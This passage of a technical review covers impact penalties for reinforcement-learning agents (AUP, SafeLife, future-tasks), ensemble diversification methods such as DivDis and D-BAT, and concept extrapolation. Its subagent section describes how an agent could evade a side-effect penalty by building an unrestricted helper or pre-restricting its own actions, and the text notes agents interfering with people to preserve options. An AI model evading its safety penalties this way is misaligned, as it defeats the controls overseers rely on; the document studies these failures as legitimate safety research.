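These grids had only dozens of states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced harder tests and observed that AUP needed more research before anyone could apply it to large, changing worlds. SafeLife is a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread across the screen. The agent earns reward for tasks such as building grey patterns or removing red cells. The game also contains fragile green patterns, which the reward ignores. The side-effect score measures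 how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent.

A random reward for each of SafeLife's billions of states would be impossible to learn in practice. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) therefore had the agent act randomly for 100,000 steps and trained a network to compress the agent's observations into a single number, which served as the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning Q-values for this reward. In the standard set-up, it then trained on the AUP reward for 3.9 million steps while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. They compared this agent with one trained on the game's reward alone using PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

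| Task | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward compared with PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

Caution therefore did little harm to performance, and on two tasks the cautious agent even scored better. Turner and colleagues guessed that the penalty might be guiding the agent's learning as well as restraining its behavior. An agent with a cruder penalty, applied to every cell that differed from its starting state, had fewer side effects than AUP on the second and third tasks but earned less reward. On the last task it usually earned no reward, because the world kept changing whatever it did.

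The agents took these tests in the environments they had trained in, usually eight per run. Side effects tended to increase with the number of environments, though AUP still caused fewer than PPO. With a final λ of 0.5, the AUP agent became more conservative, and at higher values it stopped moving.

### Possible future tasks

One reason to care about side effects that the reward ignores is that people may want the agent to do something else in the same place later. For example, an agent that breaks a vase cannot later put flowers in it. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) therefore gives the agent extra reward for remaining able to do possible future tasks. Each task is to reach one state of the environment, and all states are equally likely to be the next task. The ability to reach a state n steps away is worth γⁿ, and a state that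 the agent has made unreachable is worth nothing.

An agent with this incentive also interferes with other people to preserve its options. In one test environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a person who will eat it. No future task can involve the dish once it is eaten, so the agent takes it off the belt. To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues imagined a reference agent that has done nothing since the start. If the real agent could reach a state in n steps and the reference agent could reach it in n′, the real agent gets credit only for the smaller of γⁿ and γⁿ′. It then gains nothing by saving an option that would have disappeared anyway. They proved that, in environments without chance events, this removes the incentive to interfere.

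The version with exact calculations and a reference agent avoided both interference and side effects in every environment small enough to run it. Without the reference agent, it took the sushi. An agent that earned extra reward only for being able to return to the starting state failed when the task required an irreversible step, because after that step it had lost the extra reward and had no reason to avoid further damage. A neural-network approximation also worked in the largest environment, but less reliably. It averaged 0.22 side effects per episode in a test with a crate, where an ordinary agent had 1, and 1.04 in a puzzle with three boxes, where an ordinary agent had 3.

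Krakovna and colleagues compare outcomes with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing since the start of the episode, because the stepwise baseline fails in another case. An agent has to open the front door to go to a shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. An agent that looks ahead is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it intends to close the door afterwards. Once it is outside, doing nothing would let the vase break, so the stepwise baseline treats the broken vase as the default and gives the agent no incentive to close the door. Comparing with never having acted does give it that incentive, because the vase would have stayed intact if the agent had never opened the door.

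But that comparison caused the trouble with the rescued vase, so each baseline solves a problem that the other has. Without chance events, the future-tasks method gives the same incentives as relative reachability with the never-acted baseline, which failed both the Offset and Correction tests, so it presumably fails them too. It also doesn't penalize gains, and such a penalty would discourage disabling an off-switch.

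Turner discussed the door in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). He had liked the stepwise baseline because it includes people's reactions to the agent in the comparison, but he agreed that it treats a gust of wind the same way as a person trying to correct the agent. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, suggested offsetting the effects of intermediate steps, such as opening a door, but not those of the final goal. Turner expected such distinctions to become messy and easy to exploit in unusual cases.

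### An agent that builds a helper

Stuart Armstrong, who had worked on earlier ways of limiting an AI's impact, found a more general weakness. The penalty depends on what the agent itself could achieve, so the agent may be able to do through something else what it would pay a penalty for doing itself. His example in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* is a gridworld in which the main goal is to have a robot press a blue button, and the single auxiliary goal is to have a robot press a red one. With the stepwise baseline, the agent can proceed as follows:

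1. It assembles a second robot next to itself. Its own fastest way to get the red button pressed is still to walk there, so the auxiliary goal's attainable utility does not change.
2. It programs the helper to do nothing for two turns and then to pursue the main goal without restriction. The agent's fastest way to the red button is still the same.
3. It switches the helper on and does nothing from then on. Doing nothing never incurs a penalty, so the helper can become as powerful as it likes.

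Looking further ahead does not necessarily help, because the agent can program its helper to preserve the agent's options only in the imagined futures that determine the penalty. If the agent does nothing in those futures, as in AUP's, the helper cannot tell them from reality, so the penalty still has some effect. But a helper is useful even then. In a variant with the never-acted baseline and a penalty only on gains, the agent must avoid becoming able to press the red button. It therefore cannot get too close to that button, and needs 28 turns to reach the blue one by a winding corridor. The helper only has to avoid pressing the red button. Because the agent cannot order it to turn aside and press that button, the helper can take the direct route in 9 turns, so building one is worthwhile if it takes fewer than 19.

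The agent can also evade the penalty without a helper. If it could prevent itself from turning while it walked, it could walk straight past the red button without ever becoming able to step on it. Armstrong concludes that an agent can evade any penalty based on its own possible future actions by restricting those actions in advance.

A possible reply is to add an auxiliary goal that rewards every state except the one just before the agent builds its helper, so that building it counts as a change. Armstrong, in a comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, objects that this would require a general definition of a helper, which he suspects is impossible. He adds that the penalty for building a helper would have to exceed the penalty for not building one. The first objection is debatable, since the designer might only have to identify the state before construction starts.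 The second is stronger, because once the agent has been penalized for building the helper, it may complete the rest of its task with little or no further penalty.

Another reply is to penalise the agent for becoming much better able to achieve its main goal. Building a helper would then incur a penalty, because the helper's purpose is to advance that goal. Turner told AXRP that there was a chance of finding a suitable measure of this kind, but he leaned towards thinking that this framework offers no clean way to stop an agent from seeking power. An agent that can restrict its own future actions might be able to distort this measure too.

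The experiments provide no evidence on this question, because their agents could move and push or change things but could not build or program anything. They support AUP as a way to keep a robot of limited ability from breaking things, which Turner by 2021 regarded as the more promising use. For very capable systems, he also expected competition to push developers into setting λ too low. Other designs still use the penalty as a component. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the Q-values with scores from any set of overseers, and Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* makes an extended version of the penalty one of five parts of an agent meant to accept correction.

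### Why random goals worked, and when they should fail

The random goals contained no information about crates, vases or green patterns, yet preserving the agent's ability to achieve them protected all three. In the Options test, about five random goals were enough. Turner and colleagues concluded that the attainable utilities of different goals must be strongly correlated. Otherwise, finding a random goal that resembled "leave the crate alone" would have taken an enormous number of tries. An agent that has shut down cannot achieve any goal, and one that has wedged a crate into a corner can no longer achieve any goal that requires the crate to be elsewhere. Turner told AXRP that he had no formal explanation in 2019 and began his later work on power-seeking to find one.

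This explanation depends on the size of the world. Suppose a patient agent can reach n states and will settle in the best one, and a random goal gives each state an independent reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The best reachable reward is then n/(n + 1) on average. If an accident puts half the states out of reach, that average falls from 0.95 to 0.91 when n is 20. When n is a billion, it falls by only about one part in a billion, because some other state is almost certainly about as good.

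A larger λ would make the penalty noticeable again but would not change what it measures. A broken vase and a permanently scratched floor tile may each rule out half of all possible states, in which case random goals give them the same penalty, even though people care far more about the vase. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* similarly notes that people often value being able to reach some states much more than others. It suggests giving those states more weight, though someone would have to supply the weights.

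Filan put the objection to Turner using the example of gas in a room. A person in the room cares about its temperature and pressure, but almost every random goal over the room's state concerns the positions of individual molecules. Turner replied that the auxiliary goals should be simple enough to learn and should have the same form as the main goal, which will usually refer to things such as objects. He is probably right, but this means the designer must tell the agent something about what matters, if only by choosing the variables.

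The SafeLife results fit this view. When Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli replaced the learned summary of the screen with a random combination of its pixels, side effects fell only slightly on three of the four tasks, though they fell by 48% on the fourth. The learned summary reflected regularities in what the agent saw, including the prominent green patterns. A designer could not count on such a summary to include something small and valuable. Surprisingly, one auxiliary goal worked better than four or eight, although more goals had helped in the gridworlds. Nobody had an explanation for this, so the success with a single goal is weak evidence about other environments.

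Auxiliary goals can also fail because they concern what the agent can do. If a robot breaks a vase, its owner loses the vase, but the penalty measures only the robot's loss. Turner's answer to Filan was that the two losses are related as long as people can correct the robot and use it to get what they want. The relation is weakest for effects far from the agent, which may hardly change what it can do. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) also notes that AUP and the future-tasks method protect the agent's own options, and instead puts a constraint on harm to others first.

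Turner and colleagues had already suggested in 2019 that a few relevant auxiliary goals might work better than many random ones. Designers could train an agent to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and use the Q-values from those tasks as auxiliary goals when giving it a more ambitious job. The agent would then avoid breaking vases, making messes and interfering with the equipment without anyone listing those side effects. The designers would still have to choose the right tasks in advance, unless the agent could learn relevant goals from its training data, such as rival hypotheses about what the designers meant.

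## Training models to disagree on new data, 2021 and 2022

Researchers have to find rival hypotheses before those hypotheses can guide an agent. In 2021 and 2022, three groups found ways to do roughly what Yudkowsky had suggested, which was to block the concept a system has learned and train it again. Each group trained several models, or several parts of one model, on the same source data and added a term to the training loss that is larger when the models or parts are more alike. The groups differed mainly in how they measured similarity.

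### Different input gradients

In *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021), Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues compared models by their input gradients. A model's input gradient at a picture measures how much a slight change to each pixel would change the model's output. If a classifier recognises cows by the grass, its gradient is large on the grass and close to zero on the cow. A classifier that uses the animal has the opposite pattern, so the two gradients barely overlap.

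For two models g₁ and g₂ and a training example x, the penalty is

δ(x) = ∇g₁(x) · ∇g₂(x),

the dot product of the gradients of each model's highest-scoring class. Teney and colleagues trained a whole collection of models at once. They minimised the sum of the models' ordinary classification losses plus λ times the sum of δ over all pairs of models and all training examples. The number λ sets how much the penalty counts.

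The penalty applies only at training examples, but it should also affect new data. Near a training example x₀, a model's output is approximately

g(x) ≈ g(x₀) + (x − x₀) · ∇g(x₀).

All the models have to give x₀ its correct label, so the first term is nearly the same for all of them. The penalty makes their gradients differ, so their predictions diverge as inputs move away from the training examples. Making the models' parameters different would not guarantee this, because two networks can have very different parameters and still compute the same function.

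The main test used collages of four small images: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. In the source data, each image was enough to predict the label. In each of the four test sets, only one image still predicted the label and the other three were randomised, so a model could score above 50% only by using that one image. The table gives the accuracy of the best model in each collection. The last column gives the accuracy of the same kind of network when only the image being tested predicted the label in training.

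| Informative image | 32 ordinary models | 96 models with the penalty | Trained on that image alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 99.7% | 95.8% | 99.7% |
| House number | 50.0% | 84.7% | 89.7% |
| Clothing | 51.2% | 71.7% | 77.4% |
| Vehicle | 50.1% | 61.7% | 68.7% |

All 32 ordinary models used only the digit, although they started from different random seeds. Models trained with the penalty specialised, each typically doing well on one test set.

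The gains on photographs were smaller. For one dataset, the models were trained on photographs of people doing six activities in typical places, such as climbing on rock, and tested on the same activities elsewhere, such as climbing on ice. The accuracy of the best of 64 models rose from 64.9% to 67.1%. On a benchmark for recognizing objects in an unfamiliar visual style, such as sketches, it rose from 82.9% to 84.2%.

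These figures are all for the best model in a collection, which Teney and colleagues identified from its test results. They defended this as a measure of what a perfect selection method could achieve, and argued that the information missing from the source data has to be supplied at some stage anyway. But they could not guarantee that a collection would contain a model that used the intended feature. A model may mix that feature with a spurious one if the collection is too small, and several models may each use a different fragment of it if the collection is too large.

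In their 2022 paper, Teney and colleagues explained why the method had needed so many models. The number of ways to make gradients differ grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, and most of them make no difference to natural pictures. Many models had satisfied the penalty by each relying on one or a few isolated pixels. The 2022 method therefore used unlabelled pictures to learn how natural pictures vary, and penalised models for being sensitive to any other variation. As few as four models could then find the features in all four parts of the collages.

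### Several heads on one network

Two other methods, both from early 2022, used unlabelled pictures more directly by comparing the models' predictions on them. One was DivDis, short for "diversify and disambiguate", by Lee and colleagues. It requires target data, meaning unlabelled inputs from the new setting, where the hypotheses may differ. In the cows and camels example, the target data might be photographs from other places, some of which show cows on sand. DivDis treats two functions as the same hypothesis if they give the same answer on every target photograph, however much they differ elsewhere.

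DivDis trains a single network whose shared body turns each input into a list of features. On top of this body sit several heads, which are output layers that each make their own prediction and represent one hypothesis. Training minimises

Σᵢ CE(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ p).

CE is the cross-entropy of head fᵢ on the source data. It is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability that the head gives to the correct label. This term keeps every head accurate on that data.

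MI is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the target data, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. For heads 1 and 2 it is

MI(f₁, f₂) = Σ p(a,b) · ln [ p(a,b) / (p₁(a) · p₂(b)) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of labels. Here p(a,b) is the share of target photographs that head 1 labels a and head 2 labels b, while p₁(a) and p₂(b) are the shares for each head separately. The mutual information is zero when the two heads' answers are statistically independent.

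KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of proportions is from another. DivDis uses it to compare the proportions of labels that a head gives on the target data, pᵢ, with the proportions the developer expects, p. If the developer expects the source and target data to have similar proportions, p can come from the source labels. Without this term, a head could label every target photograph "cow". Its labels would then give no information about another head's, so the mutual information would be zero even though the head had learned nothing useful.

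Lee and colleagues point out that simply rewarding the heads for giving different answers would not force them to rely on different features. A head could use the same feature as its rival and reverse every answer on the target data. Penalizing mutual information between the heads' answers discourages this, because a reversed answer reveals the original exactly.

They first tried the method on points in a plane. The source data filled two opposite quadrants, so either coordinate alone could predict the label, and the target data covered all four quadrants. The two heads at first learned similar boundaries, started to diverge after about 100 training steps, and ended up relying on entirely different features. A network with 20 heads learned boundaries that together spanned the whole range of straight lines consistent with the source data. Each training step took about twice as much computation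 as an ordinary one, because the network processed a batch of target data as well as a batch of source data.

### Choosing a head

Training several hypotheses in this way is called diversification. Choosing among them afterwards is called disambiguation, and it requires information that the training did not use. Lee and colleagues describe three ways to get it.

With active querying, the developer ranks the target photographs by how much the heads disagree, measured by the sum of |fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)| over all pairs of heads. A person labels the top-ranked photographs, and the developer keeps the head that gets the most of them right. Most of the experiments used 16 labels. The method resembles query by committee, but the developer uses the labels only to choose among trained heads, not to retrain them.

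With random querying, the person labels a random sample of the target data. They can do this before training, but they waste some labels on photographs that the heads classify the same way.

The developer can also inspect the heads visually with Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of a picture that most affect a head's output. Lee and colleagues tried this on pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck. On a single source picture, Grad-CAM showed that one head used the digit and the other used the vehicle. Both heads gave the same label, but anyone who knew that the label should depend on the vehicle could have chosen between them immediately.

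Scores on source data could not have shown which head to use, so the choice relies on a person's knowledge of the task. Visual inspection is likely to help less when the intended and spurious features are in the same part of the image, as the shape and colour of a traffic sign are.

### A second model as the worst case

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) proposed D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training) in *Agree to Disagree*. It comes closest to Yudkowsky's suggestion because it trains one model in the ordinary way, then another that has to differ from it. The models are separate networks with no shared body.

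Pagliardini and colleagues derived the method from a question about the first model, h₁: how badly could it do on the target data? They reasoned as follows:

1. Assume that some function h* is right on both the source data and the target data. The error of h₁ on the target data is then its disagreement with h* there.
2. Nobody knows h*, but it must be one of the functions that fit the source data.
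3. The error of h₁ therefore cannot exceed its disagreement with whichever of those functions disagrees with it most. If L_T(h₁, h₂) is the disagreement between two functions on the target data, then L_T(h₁, h*) ≤ max L_T(h₁, h₂), where the maximum is over every h₂ that fits the source data.
4. To find this worst case, train h₂ to fit the source data while disagreeing with h₁ on the target data as much as possible.

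Suppose h₁ uses the background, and each combination of animal and background makes up a quarter of the target photographs. A rival that has to be right about cows on grass and camels on sand can disagree with h₁ only about the two mixed combinations, which make up half the photographs. The error rate of h₁ is therefore at most 50%, and exactly 50% if the label depends on the animal.

In practice, D-BAT minimises the ordinary loss of h₂ on the source data plus α times an agreement term averaged over the target data. For two labels, 0 and 1, the agreement term for one photograph is

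A = −log( p₁(0) · p₂(1) + p₁(1) · p₂(0) ),

where p₁(0) is the probability that h₁ gives to label 0, and so on. The expression in brackets is the probability that the models would disagree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. As this approaches 1, A approaches zero. When there are more than two labels, D-BAT treats one model's top answer as one label and groups all the rest as the other. Each additional model has to disagree with all the earlier ones.

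The derivation also suggests training both models at once, but Pagliardini and colleagues found that this was unstable and tended to lose the simplest solution. That solution is worth keeping because nobody knows in advance whether the simplest feature is spurious.

The argument limits how wrong the first model can be but does not show that the second is right, because the function that disagrees most with h₁ may disagree with it even where h₁ is correct. But Pagliardini and colleagues proved that the second model uses the other feature in a simplified case where two binary features, such as colour and shape, always match in the source data and always conflict in the target data.

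### The two losses compared

This example shows how much the results depend on the target data. Head 1 uses the background, so it answers "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand. The first target dataset contains equal numbers of cows on grass, camels on sand, cows on sand and camels on grass. The second contains only cows on sand and camels on grass. The table compares four possible versions of head 2, using natural logarithms. It gives the mutual information for heads that are completely certain of their answers, but the D-BAT term for heads that are 99% confident, because that term becomes infinite when two completely certain heads agree. Lower values are better.

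| Head 2 | Mutual information, all four groups | D-BAT term, all four groups | Mutual information, mixed groups only | D-BAT term, mixed groups only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies head 1 | 0.693 | 3.92 | 0.693 | 3.92 |
| Uses the animal | 0 | 1.97 | 0.693 | 0.02 |
| Reverses head 1 | 0.693 | 0.02 | 0.693 | 0.02 |
| Always answers "cow" | 0 | 1.97 | 0 | 1.97 |

When all four groups are present, the animal head agrees with the background head on half the photographs and disagrees on the rest. Each of the four possible pairs of answers occurs a quarter of the time, so the answers are independent and the mutual information is zero. For the copy, only two pairs of answers occur, each half the time, so the mutual information is ln 2, or 0.693. The D-BAT term is −ln(2 × 0.99 × 0.01) = 3.92 for a photograph on which the heads agree and 0.02 for one on which they disagree, so it averages 3.92 for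 the copy and 1.97 for the animal head. Both losses are lower for the animal head than for the copy.

With only the mixed groups, the animal head disagrees with the background head every time. This is ideal for D-BAT, whose term falls to 0.02. But each head's answer determines the other's, so the mutual information is 0.693, as bad as for the copy. A different head would score better under DivDis. It would follow the animal in half the photographs of each mixed group and the background in the other half. Its answers would be independent of head 1's and contain the right proportion of cows, but half of them would be wrong.

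Pagliardini and colleagues demonstrated this failure with points in a plane. When their target data filled only the two quadrants in which the coordinates conflict, minimising mutual information gave a diagonal boundary, while maximising disagreement gave the intended vertical one. Their conclusion that mutual information is in theory the wrong measure of diversity is too strong. They described their set-up as similar to the one Lee and colleagues had used to test DivDis, but the target data in that test covered all four quadrants, where the horizontal and vertical boundaries are independent. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) later proved for a similar example that each loss gives the intended boundary on a different kind of target data.

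D-BAT has its own weakness, shown in the table's third row. When all four groups are present, a head that reverses every answer scores 0.02, far better than the animal head. The reversing head could not also fit the source data if the target photographs of cows on grass looked just like the source ones. But if the target photographs came from a different camera, a flexible network could learn to recognise the camera, use the background as usual on source photographs and reverse its answer on target photographs. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails when telling the two datasets apart is easier than learning another feature.

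The weight α therefore needs careful tuning. The best values ranged from 1 down to one in a million, and larger networks needed smaller values. Pagliardini and colleagues suggest that larger networks can more easily find ways to disagree on the target data without using different features on the source data. A large α can also make the second model less accurate when the first is right about most of the target data, because the second then has to make mistakes to disagree.

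The D-BAT term is a sum over single photographs, so it works with small batches. Mutual information depends on how often each pair of answers occurs, and estimating that takes many photographs at once.

### DivDis on complete correlations

The clearest test of DivDis used Waterbirds, a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. Lee and colleagues removed the exceptions from the source data, so every waterbird was on water and every landbird on land. They measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where a model does worst, usually one where the spurious feature points to the wrong label. Every method in the table except the single network used two models or heads.

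| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single ordinary network | 7.0% |
| Ordinary ensemble | 34.8% |
| Ordinary ensemble, better member chosen with labels | 36.0% |
| Teney and colleagues' gradient penalty | 33.4% |
| DivDis without the label-proportion term | 77.5% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the ordinary ensemble did worse than chance on its worst group. Using labelled target data to choose its better member raised accuracy on that group by only 1.2 percentage points, presumably because both members relied on the background. The result for the gradient penalty is weaker evidence, because Teney and colleagues had used the penalty with dozens of models.

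DivDis also had helpful target data. Its unlabelled pictures came from the dataset's validation set, in which half the birds of each kind appear on water and half on land. Bird and background are therefore independent, so a head that predicts the bird and a head that predicts the background have zero mutual information. The experiment shows that DivDis can recover a feature that ordinary training ignores, but not how often a developer will have target data like these.

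DivDis needed only a few labels to choose the right head. On the completely correlated versions of Waterbirds and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, DivDis with four labelled target examples outperformed two other methods that each used 128. One added the examples to ordinary training, and the other used them to retrain a network's last layer. Both methods needed more labels because they had to learn from labelled examples what DivDis had already learned from unlabelled ones.

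Lee and colleagues also compared DivDis with JTT and Group DRO, two methods that give extra weight to examples or groups on which a model does badly. They did not expect these methods to work here, since the source data contained no exceptions to the spurious correlation. One task was to tell whether two sentences contradict each other, using source data in which words such as "never" always accompanied a contradiction. DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 71.5%, against 40.5% for the best alternative. It also did best on three of four pairs of facial attributes from CelebA. On the fourth, where the label was wavy hair and the spurious feature was high cheekbones, it reached 67.1%, against 83.7% for Group DRO and 71.9% for ordinary training. Ordinary training probably relied less on the spurious feature here, so there was less to gain from making the heads disagree.

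### DivDis on ordinary benchmarks

When the source data contain some exceptions, other methods can use them. On the original version of CelebA, DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 55.0%, whether its settings were tuned for average accuracy or with group labels, which record whether each validation example is an exception. JTT reached 81.1% with group labels but only 40.6% when tuned for average accuracy. On the original Waterbirds, DivDis scored 85.6% with group labels and 81.0% without them, against 86.7% and 62.5% for JTT. DivDis was therefore useful to developers who didn't know the spurious feature, but JTT was more accurate for those who did.

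Camelyon17 is a large dataset of tissue images, some of which contain tumours. The test images come from a hospital that is absent from the source data, and models often do worse on them, although nobody built a spurious feature into the dataset. DivDis used 455,954 labelled images and a set of unlabelled ones, and reached 90.4% accuracy on the new hospital's images. The best of the five other methods compared, all of which also used unlabelled images, reached 86.7%.

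The chest X-rays with drains were a harder case. Lee and colleagues gave DivDis unlabelled X-rays, half of which showed drains. They measured how often a model gave a higher score to a patient with a collapsed lung than to one without. For patients who had not yet received a drain, this rose from 71.7% with ordinary training to 73.7% with DivDis. For those with drains, it fell slightly, from 90.4% to 90.2%. DivDis therefore narrowed the gap between the two groups, but the model still did much worse on patients without drains.

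It was also unclear how many hypotheses these methods could find. In 2022, Teney and colleagues wrote that DivDis and D-BAT each learned only two models and would obviously do badly on the four-part collages. Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on the collages with four heads. The best heads scored 99.4% on the digit, 75.1% on the house number and 66.1% on the clothing, but only 53.4% on the vehicle, where guessing gives 50%. So DivDis could find more than two features, though it largely missed the hardest. With two heads, the scores on the three harder images were lower, so a developer who doesn't know how many features predict the label has to guess how many heads to train.

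However, DivDis worked better on larger images. When Lee and colleagues doubled the width and height of the collages, the 2021 gradient penalty now found only the digit, while DivDis did about as well as before.

### D-BAT on shortcuts

Pagliardini and colleagues also tested D-BAT on datasets where a misleading feature correlated completely with the label. In one, each handwritten digit had its own colour in the source data and a random colour in the test data. An ordinary network learned the colours and scored 12.3% on the ten digits, while the better of two D-BAT models scored 90.2%.

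In that experiment, the unlabelled target data came from the same distribution as the test data. Developers often won't have such data, so the researchers repeated the experiments with other target data. For pictures that joined a digit to a photograph of a car or truck, for example, they used digits joined to photographs of other things, such as frogs and cats. For Camelyon17, they used images from a different hospital. The table gives the accuracy of the better of two D-BAT models.

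| Task | Ordinary network | D-BAT, target data like the test | D-BAT, other target data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing joined to a digit | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Vehicle joined to a digit | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Tumours in a new hospital (Camelyon17) | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

D-BAT helped in every case, but when the target data were unfamiliar, the vehicle model did only slightly better than chance. The target data must contain the spurious feature in new combinations, and are more useful if they also contain something like the intended feature. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) describes a later method that does not need a separate target dataset.

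These figures also depend on choosing the better model correctly. Pagliardini and colleagues chose it by its accuracy on labelled validation data. In the tests with a complete correlation, the spurious feature was random in the validation data. Like the other two groups, they therefore selected the model using information that was missing from training.

The gains were smaller where the correlation was not complete. On Waterbirds with its exceptions left in, average accuracy rose from 86.0% to 88.7%. These figures cannot be compared with the 82.4% for DivDis, which is worst-group accuracy on a harder version of the dataset. On photographs of 65 kinds of household and office objects, the change for a single model, from 50.4% to 51.1%, was within the variation between runs.

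### D-BAT and uncertainty

An ensemble can also keep all its models and average their predictions. If one model is confident that a picture shows a cow and another is confident that it shows a camel, the average is close to 50% for each, which correctly indicates uncertainty.

Pagliardini and colleagues tested this by training pairs of models to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They blended a zero and a one in varying proportions, including exaggerated blends that lay beyond either digit. The ordinary pairs were uncertain only near the boundary between the two classes, while the D-BAT pairs were also uncertain about the exaggerated blends. The D-BAT pairs had been trained to disagree on images of the digits 2 to 9, so their disagreement extended to images unlike any used to train it.

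In a larger test, the researchers trained ensembles of four models on photographs of five classes of objects, using photographs of five other classes as target data. They then showed the ensembles photographs from another collection, which were not supposed to fit any of the five training classes. The ordinary ensemble often gave its top answer a probability above 90%, while most of the D-BAT ensemble's top probabilities were below 70%. The D-BAT ensemble's accuracy on the five training classes was 91.2%, compared with 92% for the ordinary ensemble.

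The uncertainty varied a good deal between runs of the digit experiment. D-BAT requires the models to disagree on the target data but does not constrain their behavior on other unfamiliar inputs, and two models can meet that requirement in many ways.

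## Concept extrapolation and the CoinRun agent, 2020 to 2023

The methods of 2021 and 2022 produced rival classifiers. Stuart Armstrong came to similar methods by asking what an AI system should do when the concepts that define its goal stop fitting the world. He named this problem model splintering in 2020 and later founded Aligned AI, an Oxford startup, with Rebecca Gorman to work on a solution. In 2023 he and his colleagues used rival hypotheses to train an agent for CoinRun, the game in which agents had learned to run to the right instead of going for the coin.

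### When a concept comes apart

Before the twentieth century, people could define death as the heart stopping. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) point out in *Concept Extrapolation* that this definition worked because the signs of death always occurred together. If someone's heart stopped, they never woke up and their brain began to decay. After medicine advanced, a person whose heart had stopped could be out of bed the next day. A police AI using the old definition would arrest heart-transplant surgeons because it would count their patients as dead.

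Franklin and colleagues argue that every concept outside mathematics is a label for a collection of features that usually occur together. Model splintering happens when the features stop occurring together and it becomes unclear what the label applies to. This can happen because the world changes, as happened with the concept of death, or because the system learns a new way to describe the world.

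Some concepts have a single clear successor. The meaning of energy, for example, changed slightly when physicists moved from Newton to relativity, but it is clear which modern quantity replaced the old one. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong gives temperature as an example of a concept with two successors. One is the physicist's quantity, the rate at which a system's energy changes with its entropy, and the other is how hot or cold something feels. A metal spoon and a wooden spoon from the same freezer have the same temperature in the physicist's sense, but the metal one feels colder. Anyone who asked a machine to make two spoons equally cold would have to say which sense they meant.

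Armstrong also has a mathematical version. Suppose that an agent's reward R depends on the features in its old model of the world, and that the agent adopts a new model with more features. Wherever the old model applies, let q translate a situation e* from the new description into the old one. A new reward function R* extends R if

R*(e*) = R(q(e*))

for every such situation. The reward has splintered if several reasonably simple extensions disagree about situations that the old model did not cover. These extensions are rival hypotheses, and the situations that the old model covers play the part of the source data. The extensions have to be simple because there are always absurd ones, such as a function that rewards every diamond except one. Armstrong told AXRP that he was unsure whether the formalism was useful except as an aid to thinking. It is so general that he could easily construct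 examples in which extending a concept is trivial and others in which it is hopeless.

The proposed remedy is concept extrapolation. Armstrong's collection of posts, *Concept Extrapolation*, describes this as the skill of extending a concept or goal safely from a narrow training situation to a more general one. The system first generates candidate extensions, then either chooses among them, perhaps by asking a person, or acts in a way that is acceptable under all of them. Armstrong thinks people pay too much attention to the choice. He told AXRP that if a system is choosing between making videos of happy people and making people happy, most of the problem is already solved, because the right goal is among the candidates. He regards asking a person as a stopgap for current systems.

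He also learned from working on images that the candidate hypotheses come from the unlabelled data, because those data determine which of the many possible distinctions matter. Suppose every training picture shows either two zeros, one above the other, or two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a classifier could also use the upper left curve of one zero, or any of hundreds of other fragments. If the unlabelled pictures include many with a zero above a one, the useful hypotheses are "top digit" and "bottom digit". If they instead contain digits with mismatched left and right halves, the useful hypotheses concern the halves.

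### The HappyFaces benchmark

Aligned AI built the HappyFaces image dataset to measure how well an algorithm can generate candidates. Each image shows a face with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written across it. In the labelled set, every smiling face has "HAPPY" and every unsmiling face has "SAD", so the labels fit both a classifier of expressions and a classifier of text. The unlabelled set contains all four combinations of expression and word, but doesn't identify which image has which. The algorithm must produce one classifier for expression and one for text. Aligned AI scores them on a validation set with equal numbers of each combination and has kept back a similar test set.

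The difficulty depends on the mix rate, the share of unlabelled images in which the face and the word conflict. The benchmark has two scores:

- the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers are more than 90% accurate
- the average performance over mix rates from 0% to 30%, on a scale where perfect performance is 1

An accuracy of 75% is easy to reach, because two classifiers that both read the word would get all the words and half the expressions right. Aligned AI's own method reached 92.5% at a mix rate of 10%, and its average over the whole range of mix rates was 0.903.

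DivDis works best at a mix rate of about 50%, because it penalises mutual information between its heads. At a mix rate of 10%, with the groups otherwise balanced, the two correct classifiers have a mutual information of 0.37, more than half the 0.69 of two identical classifiers. The penalty would therefore push the heads away from the correct classifiers. Low mix rates matter because a system that needs thousands of conflicting examples will have acted on many of them before it detects the conflict.

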